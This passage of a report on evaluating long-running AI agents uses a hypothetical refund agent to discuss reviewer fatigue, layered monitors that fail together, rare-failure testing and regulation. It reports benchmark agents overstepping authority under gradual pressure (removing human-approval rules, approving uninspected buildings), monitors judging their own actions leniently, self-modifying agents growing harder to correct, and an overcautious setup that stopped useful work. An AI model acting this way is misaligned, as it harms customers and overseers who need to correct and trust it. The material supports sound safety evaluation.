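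*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for more approvals can make a system less safe when reviewers' attention is limited. Suppose the retailer sends a reviewer the 50 most doubtful refund claims each day. These include 60% of all wrong refunds, and the reviewer catches 90% of those, or 54% of the total. If the retailer sends 500 claims a day instead, they include 95% of the wrong refunds, but the tired reviewer catches only 40% of those, or 38% of the total. These numbers are illustrative, and the best number of claims to send depends on how quickly real reviewers tire.

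*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft argued for asking people to review only uncertain or higher-impact actions. It also cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt agents more often. These users may have moved from checking every action to watching the run, which could be an improvement if they interrupt at the right moments.

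*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists several remedies. Organisations can rotate reviewers between tasks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and audit past decisions. They can also make sure reviewers don't benefit from what they approve. At the retailer, a manager whose bonus depends on clearing claims quickly should not review refunds.

### Why several layers can fail together

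Suppose that a gate, a monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of unauthorised refunds. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose a fifth of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, such as a misleading note that all three rely on. That cause alone lets through 2% of unauthorised refunds, 20 times the independent rate. Of the 600 that the agents attempt each month, about 12 would get through instead of fewer than one.

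| Layers | Share of unauthorised refunds that all layers miss |
|---|---|
| Three that each miss 10%, with independent misses | 0.1% |
| Three that each miss 10%, with a fifth of misses from a shared cause | 2.1% |
| Four that each miss 10%, with a fifth of misses from a shared cause | 2.0% |
| Two that each miss 10%, with a fifth of misses from a shared cause, plus an unrelated one that misses 30% | 0.8% |

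A fourth layer with the same weakness as the other three adds almost no protection. But replacing one of the three with a cruder check that fails for unrelated reasons more than halves the number of problems that get through.

A monitor built on the same base model as the agent is likely to share some of its blind spots, and even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. On another set of questions, models agreed more often if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. As models improve,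 they may therefore become worse at catching one another's mistakes, even as they make fewer of them.

These studies measured agreement on exam questions, not the share of an agent's harmful actions that a monitor would miss. But Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another, and the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. A monitor that would have approved the same refund could fail in the same way.

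Models can also be too lenient with their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the same action when it appeared in the conversation as something the model had just done and when a user presented it in a fresh context. Models tended to rate actions as safer or more correct when they appeared as their own. When a model wrote and judged code in the same response, the chance that it rated a working piece of code above a faulty one fell from 99% to 89%. Merely telling the model that it had written the code had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

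The bias was strongest when models judged actions they had actually just produced. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers often test monitors on fixed examples from elsewhere, which can make monitors look more reliable than they are in use. Chen and colleagues also point out that the signals developers use to train long-running agents may rest on the same assumptions as those they use to evaluate them, in which case training and testing could share a weakness.

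The retailer can avoid much of the leniency by running the monitor in a fresh context. Using a different base model should reduce the shared blind spots, but the same false note can still mislead both models. The monitor therefore needs the original evidence too, such as the carrier's record and the manager's message.

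## Testing and approving the whole system

Testing only the base model is not enough to predict how many unauthorised refunds will reach customers, because gates, caps, notes and reviewers all change the number. The retailer has to test the whole system, which takes a great many runs when failures are rare.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the retailer wants to show that an unauthorised refund gets through in fewer than 1% of 30-day runs. If the true rate were 1%, the chance that N independent runs would all be clean would be 0.99^N, which falls below 5% at 299 runs. About 300 clean runs therefore put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This is an example of the rule of three, which says that if N independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996.

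At 6,000 steps each, 300 runs take 1.8 million steps. The retailer needs 473 runs if it tolerates one failed run, and 628 if it tolerates two. Before testing, it must decide how many failures to tolerate, because an operator who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will pass too many bad agents.

An agent must be much better than the target to pass reliably. One that fails in 0.5% of runs meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If it fails in 0.1% of runs, the chance is 74%.

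The rule also covers only the failures that somebody detects. If the staff who check the results miss a fifth of unauthorised refunds, the retailer needs about 375 runs that look clean instead of 300. If all the runs use claims from the same month, they are poor evidence of how the system will behave in the weeks after Christmas.

Test runs are an impractical way to show that a disaster is rare enough. To show that the agent publishes the customer database in fewer than one run in 100,000, the retailer would need 300,000 runs without a leak. It would do better to deny the agent access to the full database and check that the restriction works.

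### When short trials can replace long ones

The retailer could collect the same 1.8 million steps from 9,000 single-day trials, which are easier to run in parallel. If the per-step failure rate never changes, the two tests are equivalent. By the rule of three, 9,000 days without a failure would imply a daily failure rate below 1 in 3,000 and a 30-day rate below 1%.

But suppose the agent's rate of unauthorised refunds is 1 in 10 million for 20 days, then rises to 1 in 10,000 when compaction drops a manager's instruction. If every trial starts afresh, there is an 84% chance that none of the 9,000 trials will contain an unauthorised refund. Yet 18% of full runs would contain one, so about 54 of 300 would reveal the problem.

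If the rate of slips rises only after the first one, short trials still correctly estimate the share of runs with at least one slip, but they underestimate how many slips follow. In their survey of long-running agents, Chen and colleagues cite evidence of two patterns that a constant rate would not produce: coding agents show signs of strain before they fail, and their failures cluster at a particular stage of a run.

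The basic formula can be useful even when steps aren't independent. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, consider the moments at which an agent could break a safety rule. If the chance of a violation at each such moment is at least ε after every possible history without one, the chance of a violation within n moments is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n. If the chance at each moment is instead never more than ε, the same expression is an upper limit. The retailer wants that upper limit, but it is valid only if the chance stays at or below ε after every violation-free history, including those an agent builds up by day 29.

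As a compromise, the retailer could save the agent's context and notes on days 10, 20 and 29 of a few dozen full runs, then start many single-day trials from each saved state. This costs less than 300 full runs, though it would miss a state that only one run in a hundred reaches.

### Tests with long or gradual sequences

In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 157 sequences of office requests. Most sequences begin with harmless file edits and later include a dangerous one. In one example, the user asks the agent to explain a company's policy for releasing AI models, update a threshold in it, find out what is delaying a release, and finally remove the requirement for human approval. The researchers counted a run as a failure only if the file ended up in a state they had defined as unsafe.

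The agents made the unsafe change 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. Dangerous requests succeeded more often between the third and tenth turns than in the first turn. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 72% of the slowest-building sequences, compared with 23.1% overall. However, sequences with different timing also contained different requests, which may explain some of the gap.

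In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared run lengths more directly. They tested 12 models on 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user presses the agent to overstep its authority. In one, an agent checks a building's records, finds that a fire-safety inspection is still pending, and two turns later approves the building anyway. With a limit of four turns, 47.1% of runs were unsafe. They then repeated 180 runs with a limit of ten turns, and the unsafe share rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. In the 35 runs designed to test stability over long tasks, it rose from 62.9% to 80.0%, but it didn't change in the 35 runs on drifting objectives.

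*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark whose runs average 14.7 turns. Having the simulated user adapt to the agent's replies raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of unsafe runs from 1% to 4%. All 13 models failed more often when the researchers allowed more turns. The table compares GPT-4o's results with what a constant failure rate of 5% per turn would produce.

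| Turns allowed | GPT-4o's unsafe runs | Expected at a constant 5% per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 11% | 19% |
| 8 | 17% | 34% |
| Full run (14.7 on average) | 22% | 53% |

The increase is therefore not evidence of compounding. Neither is the result of the ten-turn test by Jia and colleagues, in which 49.4% of runs were unsafe. A constant rate per turn would have produced about 76%, although some runs ended before ten turns. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard scenarios could explain both results. A one-turn test would still have missed most of GPT-4o's failures.

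Users in these three benchmarks ask for something they shouldn't, but Shen and colleagues tested agents whose users don't. Their benchmark has 103 scenarios in which a user gives an agent a task and a safety rule, talks about other things, and then asks the agent to resume the task. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely about 1% of the time after a short conversation, and also after a long one if the user repeated the rule. Without the reminder, it did so 12.4% of the time after a long conversation. The rule was still in the context, so compaction can't explain the difference. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens, a small fraction of what the refund agent would read in a month.

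Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that stores each rule, restores it when the task resumes and checks actions before they take effect. With it, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, which were five attempts at each of 103 scenarios. If attempts at the same scenario usually turn out alike, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of unsafe completions closer to 3% than to the 0.6% that independent runs would give.

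### Reporting failures per step and per run

A failure rate per run means little without the length of the run. The refund agent's 45% per month and 2% per day describe the same behaviour. A per-step rate lets the retailer compare runs of different lengths, but it doesn't show whether 600 unauthorised refunds came from 451 agents or from ten. The retailer needs both the per-run and per-step rates, and should report them separately for the first and last weeks to show whether they change.

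Per-step rates also depend on what counts as a step. The refund agent pays about 1,200 refunds in 6,000 steps, so its rate of 1 in 10,000 steps equals 1 in 2,000 payments. If engineers split every action into two steps, the per-step rate would halve, but the number of wrong refunds would stay the same. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by counting opportunities to break a rule instead of steps.

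Repeated runs reveal failures that single runs miss. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of tests when Asif and colleagues ran each test once, and failed 8% at least once when they ran each test five times. Bisconti and colleagues ran each sequence only once per model, so their results can't distinguish sequences that fail every time from those that fail occasionally.

Safety figures also need to be reported alongside a measure of useful work. Bisconti and colleagues found that switching GPT-5.3 Codex from their own harness to one based on OpenAI's Codex cut unsafe changes from 23.1% to 3.8%. But the agent then rarely made harmless changes either, and its score for combining usefulness with safety fell from 68.5% to 0.6%. For the retailer, the equivalent would be an agent that makes no unauthorised refunds because it makes almost no refunds at all.

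*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing release decisions on both final outcomes and what happens along the way, such as how often the agent breaks a constraint. This requires reliable labels. In a check by Jia and colleagues, two people agreed 80% of the time on whether a run was safe, and the language model used as a judge agreed with people 78% of the time. Such labels are too unreliable to establish a failure rate of 1%. The retailer can instead compare each payment with the order, the policy and the carrier's record.

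### When an approval lapses

A test result applies to the system that the retailer tested. In Chen's experiments on compaction, GLM-5.1 broke company rules much more often when another model wrote its summaries. The retailer could therefore invalidate its earlier tests by changing only the model that writes summaries.

| What changes | Why the old result may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
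| Base model, including one that only writes summaries | Any per-step rate may have changed | The full set of runs |
| Harness | The agent may see different information or lose a rule | Full-length runs |
| Tools or permissions | The agent can do things that no test covered | The hazard analysis, then runs that use the new access |
| Refund policy | Notes and gates may still follow the old policy | Gates on old and new claims, and runs that start with old notes |
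| Notes and scripts | The agent follows different precedents | Single-day trials that start from the current notes |
| Other agents | Errors may spread by new routes | Small groups with a planted bad note |

The refund agent's notes change every day, and the retailer can't repeat 300 runs each time. It could instead approve a range of conditions, such as notes that expire after a week and scripts that an engineer has reviewed. The approval would lapse if the system left that range or if monitoring after release detected a change in its behaviour.

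An agent that alters its own learning is harder to certify. In a June 2026 paper on self-modifying agents, Wang and colleagues argue that a certificate for the current agent does not cover later versions of it. A behavioural test measures how the agent acts now, but its future behaviour also depends on which concepts it can represent, how strongly new evidence affects it and which changes to itself it accepts. The agent may be able to alter all of these.

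As a remedy, they propose directly testing how the agent responds to correction, by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes on new cases. The system would reject any self-modification that pushed this response below a minimum, and the check would be kept where the agent cannot edit it. Their experiment offers little support for this. When a small classifier was trained beyond a set limit, its accuracy was almost unchanged (91.5% instead of 91.7%), but it gained 0.44 percentage points from corrections instead of 0.50. This difference in gains is much smaller than the variation between runs.

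The retailer could still use such a test, because notes can also make the refund agent harder to correct. On day 1 and day 25, a manager could tell a test copy that claims for signed-for parcels need her approval, then give it ten such claims, each worded differently. If it followed the instruction nine times on day 1 and five times on day 25, the retailer should not extend the agent's approval, even if it still passed the ordinary tests.

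### What current rules examine

The EU's AI Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model is the trained component, which many products can share. A system is the software a company puts to use. The Act's strictest duties for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs and allow for human oversight. A refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer also used it to filter job applications.

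The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing-industry federation. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so for now EU law places more demands on the model than on most systems built around it.

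Bisconti and colleagues argue that the high-risk duties, once they apply, will require tests of whole sequences, because gradual pressure on an agent is foreseeable misuse. They also argue that an agent which edits its own operating limits may count as substantially modified, which would require a new assessment. Both points are their interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. They cite draft European Commission guidance under which AI systems linked in a high-risk use would be high-risk as a whole. In July, the law firm Paul, Weiss described the guidance as still a draft.

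Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and updated it to version 1.5 in May. The framework advises organisations on how to deploy agents responsibly, starting with assessing and limiting the risks. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists accuracy, compliance with policy and use of tools among the things to test before deployment. The May update added advice and case studies on multi-agent systems and agents supplied by third parties, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). A retailer could test accuracy, compliance and tool use in single-day trials, so it would still have to decide for itself how long the tests should run.

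### Who is responsible when several companies build the agent

The retailer may buy its model from one company and its harness from another. Bisconti and colleagues consider an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. In their reading of the AI Act, the company that sells the agent is the provider and has the main duties for high-risk systems, unless its terms and marketing consistently rule out such uses. The employer is the deployer and has its own duties. If a third company made the model, it has separate duties for general-purpose models. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one, takes on the provider's duties.

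Legal categories don't settle who should run which test. A sensible division follows what each company can change.

| Company | What it controls | What it should test |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Training | Violations after long histories and on tasks the agent cannot finish |
| Harness builder | Context, compaction and tool calls | Whether rules survive compaction, and what happens when a gate crashes |
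| Retailer | Policy, permissions, data and staff | Full runs on its own claims, and its ability to stop the agent |

Suppose compaction drops the manager's instruction about signed-for parcels, and the agent pays for one without her approval. The model maker can show that its model follows such instructions when it sees them. The harness builder can point out that it advises users in its manual to put permanent rules in the system prompt. Both companies' tests may have passed, and only a full run of the assembled system would have revealed the failure.

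Only the retailer can carry out that run, but it may not know when the other two have changed something. Its contracts should therefore let it stay on a fixed version of the model and harness, and should require enough advance notice of any change for it to repeat the tests.
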